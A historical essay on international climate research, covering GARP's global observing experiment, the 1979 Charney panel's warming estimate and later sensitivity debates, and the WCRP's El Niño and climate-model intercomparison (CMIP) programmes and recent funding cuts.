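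| Equipment | Number | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites that stay above one point on the equator | 5 | United States (3), Japan, European Space Agency |
| Satellites in orbit over the poles | 4 | United States, Soviet Union |
| Ships measuring tropical winds | More than 50, not all at once | Soviet Union (13), United States (6), India (4) and others |
| Drifting buoys | 368, of which 301 were in the southern hemisphere | Eight countries supplied most of them |
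| High-altitude balloons | About 160 in each special period | NCAR scientists launched them |
| Airliners with automatic instruments | Nearly 100 | Airlines from about a dozen countries |

American aircraft also dropped instruments by parachute over the tropical oceans and obtained more than 4,000 wind profiles.

The Soviet Union was supposed to provide one of the five equatorial satellites. When it announced a delay, American agencies moved an old, partly broken satellite over the Indian Ocean. The United States could operate only two such satellites at a time, so the European Space Agency received the data at a station in Spain, using an American antenna. GARP could not make a country keep its promise, but the other partners had enough spare equipment to replace the Soviet satellite.

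Twenty-two data centers sent their work to GFDL and to a new European forecasting center in England for final analysis. The finished record held about 14 billion bits, less than two gigabytes, yet checking it was expected to occupy GFDL's computer for most of a year. To work out which instruments were worth keeping, researchers could then remove one kind of observation, such as the satellite soundings, rerun a forecast and see how much worse it became.

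In one set of such trials, the satellite data improved forecasts over North America and Europe only slightly on average, although the number of useful four- and five-day forecasts there rose substantially. The gain was much larger over Australia, which is surrounded by ocean. The new data thus helped most where the old data were poorest, as the argument for global observation had implied.

GARP fell well short of two-week forecasts. In 1980, the European center's forecasts for the northern middle latitudes were useful for five or six days on average. Reliable forecasts later reached nine or ten days, according to Lab Manager's *Predictability Limit*. Rasmussen writes that five-day forecasts became more accurate than two-day forecasts had been in the 1970s.

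Better observations were only part of the reason. When researchers reran forecasts for 1950 to 1970 with modern models and the old data, they gained about two days in the northern hemisphere, so the observations available at the time could have supported better forecasts. In the southern hemisphere, the old data were too sparse for a better model to help much. Weather services did not make good use of satellite measurements in their models until the 1990s. GARP's most lasting contribution to forecasting was probably the equipment it tested, since many of its instruments became part of the World Weather Watch.

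### From forecasts to climate

GARP had two official aims. The first was to understand the atmospheric changes that produce weather, and so improve forecasts from one day to several weeks ahead. The second was to understand what determines the atmosphere's average behavior, as a basis for explaining climate. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *Oceanographic Components of the Global Atmospheric Research Programme (GARP)* (1978) predicted that the emphasis would shift to the second aim after the global experiment. Scientists would then try to estimate how climate responds to natural events and human activities, which would require models that included the ocean.

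During the 1970s, drought brought disaster to the Sahel in Africa, and two severe winters in a row disrupted the economy in parts of North America, which gave governments their own reasons to want a climate programme. In June 1979 the WMO adopted a World Climate Programme, and in 1980 the programme's research branch, the World Climate Research Programme, took over from GARP. Conway writes that the change recognized the completion of GARP's original mission. That is fair if the mission was to build a global forecasting system, but not if it was to forecast two weeks ahead.

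The aim of improving weather forecasts helped climate research a great deal. It gave governments a reason to pay for satellites and shared data, and the same models could be used to study climate. Soviet and American scientists could work together on weather because both countries wanted better forecasts. Governments of the 1960s probably would not have lent fleets of ships to study global warming, a subject few scientists then worked on steadily.

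But a forecasting program did not supply everything that climate research needed. The global experiment lasted one year, while climate records have to continue for decades, and someone forecasting a few days ahead has little use for measurements of carbon dioxide or the deep ocean. The political incentives differed too. A country that shares its weather data gets better forecasts within days, while a finding about climate may give it a reason to burn less coal. White's *Science, Politics, and International Atmospheric and Oceanic Programs* (1982) called GARP "remarkably successful" but warned that its differences from the climate program mattered more than the similarities, and proposed a fresh start in organizing the climate program.

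## The Charney report of 1979 and the first agreed estimate of warming

In July 1979, the same year the WMO adopted its World Climate Programme, nine scientists spent five days in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, estimating how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Modelers had published estimates since 1967, but the estimates differed and officials had no good way to choose between them. The panel agreed on about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C.

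### How the question reached the Academy

Two summer studies had already looked at warming from carbon dioxide. In July 1970 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long Study of Critical Environmental Problems, and a year later about 30 scientists from 14 countries met near Stockholm for a Study of Man's Impact on Climate. Both groups also covered many other pollutants. For carbon dioxide they relied mainly on Manabe and Wetherald's single-column model, and they mostly asked for more monitoring and research.

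By the late 1970s President Carter wanted to replace imported oil with synthetic fuels made largely from coal, which would add carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, wrote him a memo about the gas in July 1977, according to the history website All Our Yesterdays. In early 1979 Press's office asked the National Academy of Sciences for an independent assessment.

The Academy's Climate Research Board, under the meteorologist Verner Suomi, narrowed the request to how well scientists could predict the effect on climate if carbon dioxide rose on a known schedule, so the panel did not have to forecast how much coal the world would burn. Suomi wrote that the board had looked outside its membership for "unbiased viewpoints," although the National Research Council's list of board members includes one of the panel's nine members, the former Livermore modeler Chuck Leith.

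Jule Charney chaired the panel. Akio Arakawa and Bert Bolin were also members, as were specialists in radiation and the oceans.

### Five model runs

The panel based its estimate mainly on five GCM experiments, three by Manabe's group at GFDL and two by Hansen's group at the Goddard Institute. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa et al., 1979) labels the two sets M and H. In the table, a "wet surface" is an ocean that supplies moisture but stores no heat, and a "shallow layer" is one that stores heat but has no currents.

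| Run | Map | Ocean | Seasons | Clouds can change | Warming for doubled CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Simplified slice of one hemisphere | Wet surface | No | No | About 3°C |
| M2 | Simplified slice of one hemisphere | Wet surface | No | Yes | About 3°C |
| M3 | Realistic globe | Shallow layer | Yes | No | About 2°C |
| H1 | Realistic globe | Shallow layer | Yes | Yes | 3.5°C |
| H2 | Realistic globe | Wet surface | No | Yes | 3.9°C |

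Only M1, Manabe and Wetherald's 1975 experiment, had been published. The panel knew H1 from a research proposal, M2 from a manuscript, and the other two from the modelers themselves. M3 simulated a quadrupling of carbon dioxide. To estimate the warming from a doubling, the panel halved M3's warming, because in M2 a doubling had produced about half as much warming as a quadrupling. The panel left out a British experiment because its modelers had fixed the sea surface temperature, which largely determined the result the panel was trying to find.

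Arakawa examined the runs closely. He was partly judging his own work, since Hansen's model used his method, but he also knew better than almost anyone where such models went wrong. The two groups differed most in how they parameterized tropical thunderclouds. Hansen's clouds did not mix with the drier air around them, so they rose too high and carried up too much moisture, while Manabe's did not rise high enough. When Hansen's group tried Manabe's formula in a version of its own model, much less vapor and cloud reached the upper air. Snow and ice also extended too far toward the equator in H1, which made the snow and ice feedback too strong, and not far enough in M1 and M2, which made it too weak.

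Charney and colleagues therefore treated Hansen's results as too high and Manabe's as too low. They took 2 degrees from M3 as the lower bound and 3.5 degrees from H1, the more realistic of Hansen's two runs, as the upper bound. They then widened the range by judgment and called the resulting bounds "at best informed guesses." They subtracted only half a degree at the bottom because they had found no evidence of a strong effect that would reduce the warming. They added a full degree at the top because they were unsure about high clouds. This gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5 degrees, with a most probable value near 3.

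The panel also used simpler models to make a rough estimate of 1.6 to 4.5 degrees, with 2.4 as the likely value. It is reassuring that this range matches the one based on five runs from two laboratories, but the same people made both judgments in the same weeks. The range from those five runs could easily have been too narrow.

### The arithmetic of warming

The simpler estimate used a short formula:

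warming = extra heating ÷ extra heat lost to space per degree of warming

Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.9 watts of heating to each square meter of the Earth. A warmer planet also radiates more heat, and if nothing but temperature changed, each degree would send about 3.2 more watts per square meter to space. The planet regains its balance when the extra loss equals the extra heating:

3.9 ÷ 3.2 = 1.2 degrees

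Charney and colleagues used 4 for both numbers and got 1 degree. They trusted the heating figure to within 25 percent because laboratory and satellite measurements supported the methods behind it. Calculating it still took care, and an interim report that year by the geophysicist Gordon MacDonald and others had put the heating at 6 to 8 watts, up to twice the right value.

Feedbacks change the second number. They reduce the extra heat that the planet loses for each degree of warming, so it has to warm further before it regains its balance. If they cut the loss from 3.2 watts to 1.3, the warming becomes:

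3.9 ÷ 1.3 = 3.0 degrees

Water vapor has the largest effect, and the panel calculated that it alone roughly doubles the warming. A smaller effect offsets part of this, because rising moist air in the tropics warms the upper atmosphere more than the surface, and the warmer upper air loses heat to space more easily. Melting snow and ice add to the warming. The panel's best guess was that the melting reduced the heat loss by a further 0.3 watts per degree, but it thought anything from 0.1 to 0.9 was possible.

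### Why clouds dominate the doubt

Clouds are harder because they both cool and warm the planet. Low clouds mainly reflect sunlight, so losing them warms the surface. High, thin clouds let most sunlight in but trap outgoing heat, so gaining them also warms it. The panel worked out that 1 percent more cloud at every height would reflect 0.9 watts of sunlight and trap 0.5 watts of heat, for a net cooling of 0.4. A modeler therefore has to predict the amount and height of clouds that are far smaller than a grid box. In the tropics, M2 had fewer high clouds after the doubling, while H1 and H2 had more.

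The panel called cloud modeling one of the "weakest links" in the effort. Modelers can adjust a cloud formula until it reproduces today's clouds, but the panel pointed out that this doesn't guarantee the formula will respond correctly to more carbon dioxide.

Small errors matter because the heat loss is the bottom number in a division. Suppose the true loss is 1.3 watts per degree, and a modeler gets the cloud feedback wrong by 0.4 watts in either direction:

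3.9 ÷ 1.7 = 2.3 degrees

3.9 ÷ 0.9 = 4.3 degrees

An error of the same size lowers the estimate by 0.7 degrees in one direction and raises it by 1.3 degrees in the other. This is why scientists have found very high sensitivities harder to rule out than very low ones.

Clouds are still a dominant source of uncertainty, according to *Recent cloud controlling factor analyses indicate higher climate sensitivity* (Wilson Kemsley, Nowack and Ceppi, 2026). Researchers are also still finding new ways in which clouds respond. According to *高濃度二氧化碳加速低層雲消散，放大全球暖化效應* (TechNews, July 2026), a team from the California Institute of Technology and Google found that adding carbon dioxide directly thins the low clouds that shade subtropical oceans, by changing how infrared radiation passes through the air.

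### What narrowed the range

The IPCC kept the range of 1.5 to 4.5 degrees in its first three assessments. In 2007 it raised the lower end to 2 degrees and gave about 3 as the most likely value. In 2013 it put the lower end back to 1.5 and gave no single best figure, because different kinds of evidence gave different values, as Pearce (2013) noted. Estimates from observed warming were around 2 degrees, while studies of feedbacks supported the upper part of the range, according to an article on the website Skeptical Science by scientists who later worked on the problem.

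In 2015 the World Climate Research Programme held a workshop at a Bavarian castle to start resolving the conflict. Sherwood, Webb and 23 colleagues published the result in 2020 as *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*. They used three kinds of evidence: how individual feedbacks work, how the planet has warmed since the nineteenth century, and how it warmed and cooled in the distant past. For each possible sensitivity, they estimated how likely each kind of evidence would be if that value were correct, then combined the answers. A value had to fit all three reasonably well to remain likely.

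Sherwood and colleagues estimated a 66 percent chance that the sensitivity lies between 2.6 and 3.9 degrees. A value below 2 was hard to reconcile with any of the three kinds of evidence. The best evidence against a value above 4.5 was the last ice age, which would have been colder if the climate were that sensitive. They also found that the climate could have warmed fairly little in the twentieth century even if sensitivity were high, which removed much of the conflict of 2013. When they changed their starting assumptions or left out whole lines of evidence, the 66 percent range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 degrees.

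The three kinds of evidence are not fully independent, because researchers use GCMs to interpret all of them. Sherwood and colleagues warned that an error in the models could carry over from one kind to another. Still, their estimate drew on ice ages and the temperature record, neither of which the 1979 panel had used for its own.

In 2021 the IPCC adopted a likely range of 2.5 to 4 degrees based on the same three kinds of evidence (*Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback*, 2026). This range is half as wide as Charney's.

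Critics have since challenged the 2020 review from both sides. In 2022 Nicholas Lewis, an independent researcher, reworked it with different data and statistical assumptions and got a central value of 2.2 degrees, with a likely range of 1.8 to 2.7. A 2025 report for the US Department of Energy used this result to argue that the accepted figure was too high. *The DOE Challenge to Sherwood's ECS Estimate* (2025), a reply to that report, cites a growing number of studies supporting a value closer to 4. Lewis and Sherwood have kept arguing over the inputs and the method. Lewis's result shows how much the estimate still depends on expert choices, but even his figure means substantial warming.

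Most of the recent evidence points to a higher estimate. It comes largely from the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the heat the planet takes in and the heat it gives off, which has doubled in recent decades (University of Leeds' *Major climate report shows Earth is getting hotter faster*). If each degree of warming sent a lot of extra heat to space, the imbalance should have grown more slowly. Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025) argued in *Science* that the trend may count against models with low sensitivity. Gergana Gyuleva and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Leipzig go further in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates of Future Warming* (2026), finding that natural fluctuations temporarily held down surface temperatures and led earlier researchers to estimate too little warming. But cleaner air also lets in more sunlight, so the imbalance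 doesn't measure feedbacks alone.

Other researchers interpreted the recent heat differently. In 2026 Boardman, Clarke and colleagues estimated the transient response, the warming when carbon dioxide doubles after rising 1 percent a year. This is lower than climate sensitivity because the oceans are still warming at that point. They got about 1.8 degrees, the same as the IPCC's central estimate, even with the record heat of 2023 and 2024 in their data. The recent studies make the bottom of the IPCC's range look less likely, but they don't yet agree on a higher figure.

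### Did the number become an anchor?

In 1998, van der Sluijs, van Eijndhoven and colleagues asked in *Anchoring devices in science for policy* why the range had hardly moved in almost two decades while models and data had changed so much. They concluded that scientists had kept the range but changed what the numbers meant. 1.5 to 4.5°C could stand for the spread of model results or for what experts believed about the real planet. Modelers, researchers in other fields and officials could each interpret it in their own way, and its stability gave policy debates a fixed starting point.

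Lahn's *Boundary Objects* traces how climate sensitivity moved into politics. Modelers first used it to compare one model with another. Assessment writers then used it as shorthand for how serious warming would be. In 1995 Bolin, by then chairman of the IPCC, included the estimated range in his main messages to governments at the first conference of the UN climate treaty, in Berlin. Once officials treated sensitivity as a fact about the planet, scientists came under pressure to measure it more exactly.

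An agreed estimate can do harm. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues warned in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that agreed figures fix policymakers' attention on the expected outcome, and that a consensus may leave out or play down the extremes. An unlikely warming of 5 degrees could matter more to a government than the difference between 2.5 and 3 degrees.

The usual reply is that the range lasted because it was right. The 2020 review supports this much better than observed warming does, because evidence that the panel never used pointed to nearly the same central value. Monash Lens' *Forty years ago, scientists predicted climate change* (2019) argues that the world warmed much as Charney's panel expected, but this is a fairly weak test, since the oceans delay the full effect and a wide range of sensitivities fits the record.

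Van der Sluijs and colleagues were right that the meaning of the range changed. The 1979 panel attached no odds to it, while in 2013 the IPCC gave the same numbers a probability of at least 66 percent. But the IPCC also moved the lower end twice when the evidence seemed to require it, then narrowed the range at both ends in 2021. So the anchor didn't stop scientists from changing the range, though it may have slowed them down.

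### The same physics and different advice

Charney's panel did not recommend a policy, but Suomi wrote in the report's foreword, "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." The panel thought the ocean could delay the full warming by several decades, so people might notice nothing until a large change was already unavoidable. Modelers had usually assumed that only the top 70 meters or so of the ocean would warm along with the air, but the panel thought winds also push water down into a much larger layer below.

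Congress had meanwhile asked the Academy for a broader study as part of a 1980 law promoting synthetic fuels. William Nierenberg, the director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography and a member of the board that had set up Charney's panel, chaired the new committee. Its report, *Changing Climate*, came out in 1983. The committee accepted the range of 1.5 to 4.5 degrees, though it thought the lower half more likely. It recommended more research, advised against an early move away from fossil fuels, and expected societies to adapt to much of the change.

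The committee favored low values partly because the world had warmed only modestly so far. To draw that conclusion, it assumed that the ocean delays warming by about 15 years whatever the sensitivity. In fact the delay grows with the sensitivity. In the simplest model of an ocean that warms evenly:

delay = heat the ocean absorbs per degree ÷ extra heat lost to space per degree

If feedbacks halve the bottom number, both the eventual warming and the delay double. In the early decades, a very sensitive planet therefore warms only a little faster than a less sensitive one, so a modest rise is little help in estimating how much warming is still to come.

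This error does not fully explain the advice. Even 2 degrees would have been a large change, and the committee also had to weigh the cost of giving up coal, uncertain forecasts of energy use, and what later generations could afford. Economists wrote some of the main chapters of its report. Charney's panel had reached agreement in a few weeks partly because Suomi's board had excluded these questions from its task. Historians still dispute whether the advice to wait came from the committee as a whole or mainly from Nierenberg.

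## The World Climate Research Programme: setting a research agenda for decades

Charney's panel disbanded after a few weeks' work, leaving questions about clouds and the ocean that would take decades to answer. Since 1980 the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) has organized much of the research on those questions. It has three international sponsors, a committee of 18 scientists and a small office in Geneva, and it funds almost no research itself.

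### From GARP to a climate program

In 1978 ICSU, the WMO and the United Nations Environment Programme held a workshop near Vienna to plan the first World Climate Conference. The organizers commissioned reviews of the state of climate science and circulated them for discussion and revision. More than 300 experts from over 50 countries, most of them invited scientists, then met in Geneva in 1979. They confirmed that carbon dioxide mattered for the climate in the long term and called for a separate climate program. According to ICSU, the preparations for the conference set a standard for many later meetings.

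The WMO and ICSU asked the WCRP to find out how far the climate can be predicted and how much people influence it, and the programme still works on both questions. UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission (IOC) became the third sponsor in 1993.

### How it steers research it does not pay for

The sponsors appoint the Joint Scientific Committee, which resembles the committee that ran GARP. It decides which problems need international work, sets up projects to study them and approves the scientists who lead each project. Many of its ideas come from workshops. In 2007, for example, scientists met in Sydney to list the gaps that the IPCC's latest report had exposed. In April 2026 the committee's leaders presented a draft paper on priorities after 2028, and some participants complained that it neglected the atmosphere.

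As in GARP, national agencies pay for the research, while the WCRP supplies a shared plan, common standards, meetings and a few staff. Agencies benefit from joining because their scientists can use the results that other countries pay for.

The WCRP's own budget is tiny compared with national spending on climate research. ICSU's *Review of the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP)* (2009) puts it at about $3 million a year from 2004 to 2007, for an office of eight staff. Slingo (2019), in *Review of the World Climate Research Programme*, estimated that the IPCC's sixth report would draw on more than $4 billion of nationally funded research. At the 2004–2007 rate, ten years of the office's budget would be less than 1 percent of that amount.

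The comparison overstates the WCRP's contribution, because countries would have paid for much of this research anyway. Julia Slingo, a former chief scientist of Britain's Met Office who had chaired a review of the program, wrote that none of the science behind the IPCC's reports would have been possible without it. That seems too strong, since modeling groups were exchanging code and staff long before 1980. The case for coordination is clearer in a project on El Niño, because it needed measurements across an entire ocean.

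### Can anyone predict El Niño?

In most years the trade winds push warm surface water toward the western Pacific, and colder water rises near South America. During an El Niño, the winds weaken and the warm water spreads back east. Rainfall shifts with it, bringing drought to some countries and floods to others.

The WCRP was already planning a study of the tropical oceans when the El Niño of 1982–83 began. It was the strongest of the century up to that time, and scientists did not notice it until it had nearly peaked. *A TOGA Retrospective* (McPhaden, Busalacchi and Anderson, 2010) gives several reasons. Few instruments in the Pacific reported promptly, and particles from a volcanic eruption made satellite readings of sea temperature too low. Scientists were also waiting for warning signs seen in earlier events, which did not appear. There was no forecast either, because nobody had built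 a model that could make one.

The Tropical Ocean Global Atmosphere program (TOGA) ran from January 1985 to December 1994. Its main question was whether scientists could predict El Niño events months ahead. A steering group of scientists designed the research, and a separate board collected governments' pledges of ships, instruments and money.

There was already a partial theory. In the 1960s the Norwegian meteorologist Jacob Bjerknes had argued that warm water in the eastern Pacific weakens the trade winds, and that weaker winds let the east warm further. Bjerknes could not explain why the warming ever stopped. During TOGA, theorists worked out an answer based on slow waves below the surface. When the winds weaken, some of these waves travel west, reflect off the far side of the ocean and return months later to cool the east. The simplest version is:

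rate of warming = a × (warmth now) − b × (warmth some months ago)

Here a and b are positive numbers that measure the strength of each effect. The first term is Bjerknes's loop, which alone would make the warming grow without limit. The second is the delayed effect of the waves, which eventually reverses the warming. This delay makes forecasts possible, because waves that will partly determine the next season's temperature are already crossing the ocean. Sea surface temperature matters most for forecasts of one to three months. Beyond one season, forecasters also need to know how much heat lies below the surface.

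Stan Hayes, of a US government laboratory in Seattle, proposed measuring that heat with a line of anchored buoys across the Pacific. Each buoy recorded the wind and the temperatures of the sea surface and upper ocean, and sent the readings ashore by satellite. The designers left out the expensive instruments that measure currents so they could afford more buoys, and the finished array had nearly 70.

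Researchers made the first successful forecast of an El Niño in 1986, eight years before the array was complete, so the buoys were not responsible for its success. By the end of TOGA, weather centers were issuing regular forecasts that were better, six to nine months ahead, than assuming present conditions would last. Over the next 15 years, better models and methods extended that lead time by another month or two.

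TOGA also changed how oceanographers shared data. They had usually kept new measurements to themselves for years while they wrote papers, but forecasters need data within hours or days, so TOGA's organizers made the readings available to everyone almost at once. In the program's second half, hundreds of scientists from more than 20 countries studied the warm western Pacific, where GARP's planners had first wanted to hold their tropical experiment.

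The El Niño of 1997 and 1998 showed that scientists had learned to forecast such events with useful but limited skill. By some measures it was even stronger than the one they had missed, and this time they followed it day by day. In December 1997 US forecasters predicted the next three months' rainfall across the country more accurately than they ever had. But forecasters had expected severe drought in India, Australia and South Africa, where rainfall turned out to be nearly normal. The models also had little success in predicting, one or two seasons ahead, how suddenly the event would begin and end.

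American agencies spent between $15 million and $39 million a year on TOGA, according to the National Research Council's *Learning to Predict Climate Variations Associated with El Nino* (1996). In 1994 that spending was under 3 percent of the US budget for global change research. The United States concentrated on the Pacific because El Niño affects North American weather. The plan covered all three tropical oceans, but the Atlantic and Indian Oceans got much less attention, and the WCRP could not fund research there itself.

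### What the end dates did

Because TOGA was limited to ten years, governments knew how long their commitment would last, and scientists had a deadline for answering their question. Ten years was too short to judge the observing system, because the last buoys went into the water in the programme's final month. Scientists persuaded the agencies to keep the buoy array going, and it later became part of the permanent Global Ocean Observing System.

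The handover to permanent operation went badly. In 2005 the head of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) ordered its research branch to transfer the array to the National Weather Service. The agency planned to finish by 2007 but had underestimated the money and technical skill required. Costs rose sharply and the buoys returned less data. In 2010 McPhaden and colleagues expected the transfer to finish in 2013, six years late. McPhaden worked at the laboratory that had devised the array, so he was not neutral, but the delay is hard to dispute. A research program can end on time and leave an instrument that needs maintenance for decades, much as Keeling's measurements needed a sponsor long after the International Geophysical Year.

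The World Ocean Circulation Experiment, which ended in 1997, studied how currents carry heat through all the world's oceans. A fixed period suited this project better, because ships could survey the ocean once and leave a record for later scientists to compare with their own measurements. This experiment too led to permanent networks. By 2010, about 1,250 drifting buoys and more than 3,000 floats, which sink and rise to measure the water at different depths, were reporting from around the world.

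In 1998 the WCRP started CLIVAR, a successor to both ocean projects, to study how climate varies and how far scientists can predict it. CLIVAR is still running, and so is the Global Energy and Water Cycle Experiment (GEWEX), now called Global Energy and Water Exchanges. GEWEX studies rain, clouds, soil moisture and the exchange of heat between land and air, and by 2026 it had four panels overseeing about 40 projects.

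Running for so long has helped GEWEX's global rainfall records, which become more valuable with each added year. But because GEWEX has no end date, nobody has to decide whether each of the 40 projects is still worth the effort.

### The reviews of 2009 and 2018

The sponsors have twice asked panels of outside experts to review the WCRP. The 2009 panel, which also reported to a group of research funders, praised the programme's science but concluded that it "lacks the focus, planning, and funding" for the work ahead. The 2005 strategy had no clear priorities or detailed plan for carrying it out. The WCRP had also added new panels on modeling and observations without closing any of the older groups with similar tasks.

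The panel also found that the WCRP was too far from the people who needed its results. Forecasting centers sent seasonal predictions to regional meetings but got little feedback. Farmers in the dry tropics might need to know about a long dry spell within the rainy season, for example, while the centers predicted whatever interested climate scientists. The panel drew on a 2006 survey of 85 scientists, funders and users, in which respondents described the program as inward-looking. Few policymakers had heard of it, which made it harder for some scientists to get grants in their own countries for WCRP projects.

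Many of the same problems remained nine years later. Slingo, New and colleagues (2018) found in *Review of the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP)* that the programme had no up-to-date strategy and had become "increasingly unwieldy" by adding groups. The committee spent most of its meetings hearing reports from these groups, and its morale was low. The sponsors had not acted on the 2009 panel's advice to meet regularly about their duties. Their 1993 agreement normally required them to pay equal shares into a joint fund, but the WMO was paying more than 80 percent.

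Slingo and colleagues wanted to replace the long-running core projects with three permanent themes and add a few research projects, each lasting five to ten years at most. They also proposed a governing board to handle money and the sponsors, so that the scientists would be free to plan research.

The WCRP reorganized under a new strategy that runs to 2028. It kept its four core projects, renaming one, and added two more. One of the new projects combines modeling and observations. The other provides regional information for decision-makers, which addresses some of the criticism about users. The WCRP also has six "Lighthouse Activities," which are meant to be quicker and more flexible, on subjects such as rainfall and the risk of abrupt change. As of May 2025, the sponsors had not yet given final approval to the first edition of the plan for carrying out the strategy.

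The committee still struggles to close groups and activities. WCRP (2025) reports that members agreed some groups duplicated one another's work, and that the committee planned to review each core project every five years. A year later, the leaders of one Lighthouse Activity said they were open to ending it in 2027. Participants in another were disappointed by the idea because some of their regional groups had only just joined.

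The committee is understandably reluctant to end projects. National agencies pay for them, so ending one saves the committee very little and may lose it the volunteers who do the work. A funder can stop a weak project by refusing the next grant, but the WCRP mostly has to persuade people to stop.

### Money in 2025 and 2026

The WCRP's finances became much worse in 2025. In May its managers prepared two forecasts of the next year's income, which appear in WCRP's *Financial Landscape And Opportunities*:

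| Source of income for 2026 | Best case (Swiss francs) | Worst case (Swiss francs) |
|---|---|---|
| US Global Change Research Program | 457,000 | 0 |
| WMO | 320,000 | 208,000 |
| Voluntary payments from other countries | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| IOC | 23,000 | 23,000 |
| Total | 950,000 | 381,000 |

These figures are not comparable with the earlier $3 million, because the budget leaves out the salaries of permanent staff. The third sponsor, the International Science Council (ICSU's successor), gives no money directly. The other two sponsors faced budget cuts. A major donor country was reviewing its support for United Nations agencies, so UNESCO had cut its budget by 30 percent as a precaution, and the WMO had made similar cuts.

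The managers planned for the worst case. The projects had asked for 1.24 million francs, and the WCRP could cover about 38 percent of that, partly by drawing on its reserve. Most core projects were to get 40,000 or 45,000 francs each. The office gave up nearly all travel, and the committee moved its 2026 meeting online.

By that meeting, in April 2026, the American grant was gone and the WMO had reduced its contribution, according to WCRP (2026). The reserve turned out to be about 260,000 francs larger than expected, and New Zealand offered some money, so the committee could give the projects somewhat more in 2027, though the reserve can't make up for the lost funding for long.

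These sums are small for a worldwide program, but they pay for the meetings where scientists agree on common experiments. National grants often do not cover such meetings. CLIVAR's leaders reported that online meetings were less effective and that they were short of money for staff.

The WCRP is now looking for private donors. It has held early talks with the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, and is preparing a pitch to banks and investors. WMO rules require a check on every company or foundation before any project begins working with it, and many members found these checks too burdensome. Some also asked how the WCRP would prevent donors from influencing the research.

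The United States remains partly involved in the program. WCRP's *Joint Scientific Committee (JSC) 2026* lists Cristiana Stan of the United States as the committee's vice-chair, and NASA and the European Space Agency are to share the cost of the GEWEX office. Cuts to American observations could do more damage than the lost grant. At the 2025 meeting, an IOC official worried about the future of the Global Ocean Observing System, which relies heavily on NOAA. GEWEX's leaders were concerned about gaps in satellite measurements of rainfall and radiation. They could not afford to replace a satellite, so they shared a letter with the agencies asking them to continue the measurements.

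## Running every climate model through the same experiments

The WCRP's best-known project is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modeling groups around the world run the same experiments and publish the results in a common format. CMIP grew out of a problem the Charney panel faced in 1979, when its five model runs gave different answers and differed in so many ways that nobody could be sure why.

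### Why the groups could not explain their disagreements

In the early 1980s each modeling group designed its own experiments and mostly analyzed its own results. If one model warmed by 4 degrees and another by 2, the difference could come from how they represented geography, the ocean, the seasons or clouds.

Researchers started with one part of the models, the programs that calculate infrared radiation. From 1982 they gave many of these programs the same descriptions of the air and compared the results. Durack, Taylor and colleagues report in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)* that the answers differed by 30 to 70 watts per square meter even for clear skies. Doubling carbon dioxide adds only about 4 watts per square meter. An error in the total radiation doesn't carry over fully into the calculated effect of doubling carbon dioxide, but these errors were far too large to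 ignore. The comparison couldn't show which programs were right, so the researchers recommended checking them against measurements of the atmosphere.

In the late 1980s modelers tested whole atmospheric models in the same way. They imposed the same change in sea surface temperature on every model, rather than letting each one calculate how much the ocean would warm, and ran a permanent July to remove the seasons. This let them compare how each simulated planet's heat balance responded to the same warming. The results from 19 model versions pointed to cloud feedbacks as the main reason their climate sensitivities differed. Charney's panel had suspected clouds but had no experiment that could isolate their effect.

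### From Livermore to CMIP

The WCRP's Joint Scientific Committee wanted a more thorough comparison, which needed a lot of computer time. Lawrence Gates, who had taken the UCLA model to RAND, led the effort to persuade the US Department of Energy to provide the computer time. In 1989 the department set up the Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison (PCMDI) at Livermore, where it already had a large scientific computing center.

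The program's first big project was the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP). Each group simulated the years 1979 to 1988 with the observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice, the same sunlight and the same carbon dioxide, so modelers could compare their results with the real weather of that decade and with one another's. PCMDI offered computer time to groups that joined, and for many this was the first chance to run their model for more than one simulated year. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project* (Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut, 2020) reports that 31 groups had taken part by 1995, nearly every group that had an atmospheric model.

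Researchers could not use AMIP to predict future warming, because it set the temperature of the sea in advance. In 1995 the WCRP started CMIP for models that joined the atmosphere to a moving ocean. The first phase only collected simulations of an unchanging present-day climate. The second, from 1997, added a run in which carbon dioxide rose by 1 percent a year. Many of these early models needed artificial corrections to the heat and water passing between air and sea to stop their simulated climate from drifting when nothing was changing it. Most models in the third phase no longer needed them.

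The later phases were much larger, as Durack and colleagues' figures show:

| Phase | Planning began | Experiments | Data (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIP | 1989 | 1 | About 1 |
| CMIP1 | 1995 | 1 | About 1 |
| CMIP2 | 1997 | 2 | About 500 |
| CMIP3 | 2003 | 12 | 39,000 |
| CMIP5 | 2008 | 37 | 1.5 million |
| CMIP6 | 2013 | 322 | More than 16 million |

The organizers skipped the number four so that CMIP5 would match the IPCC's fifth report. CMIP5 had 26 modeling groups and CMIP6 had 49. For CMIP7, now under way, the organizers expect more than 30 centers to take part and produce more than five million gigabytes of data, which would take two and a half years to download over a fast connection (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026, *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*).

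### How the comparison works

The groups start from the same input files, which give the history of greenhouse gases, sunlight, volcanic eruptions and other outside influences on the climate. Sharing these files removes one reason for models to disagree, but it also means a single mistake can affect every group. In February 2026 the organizers announced an error in CMIP7's historical ozone file. The corrected version contained about 10 percent more ozone, and the organizers asked groups that had already finished their historical runs to repeat them if they could.

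Every group must run a small set of standard experiments. In CMIP6 these were a simulation of the years since 1850, the AMIP experiment, a control run under 1850 conditions, a run in which carbon dioxide rises 1 percent a year, and one in which it suddenly quadruples. CMIP7 adds three short runs that measure how strongly each model responds to a change in the atmosphere before the ocean warms. Because the standard experiments have changed so little, scientists can compare a new model with versions from 20 years earlier.

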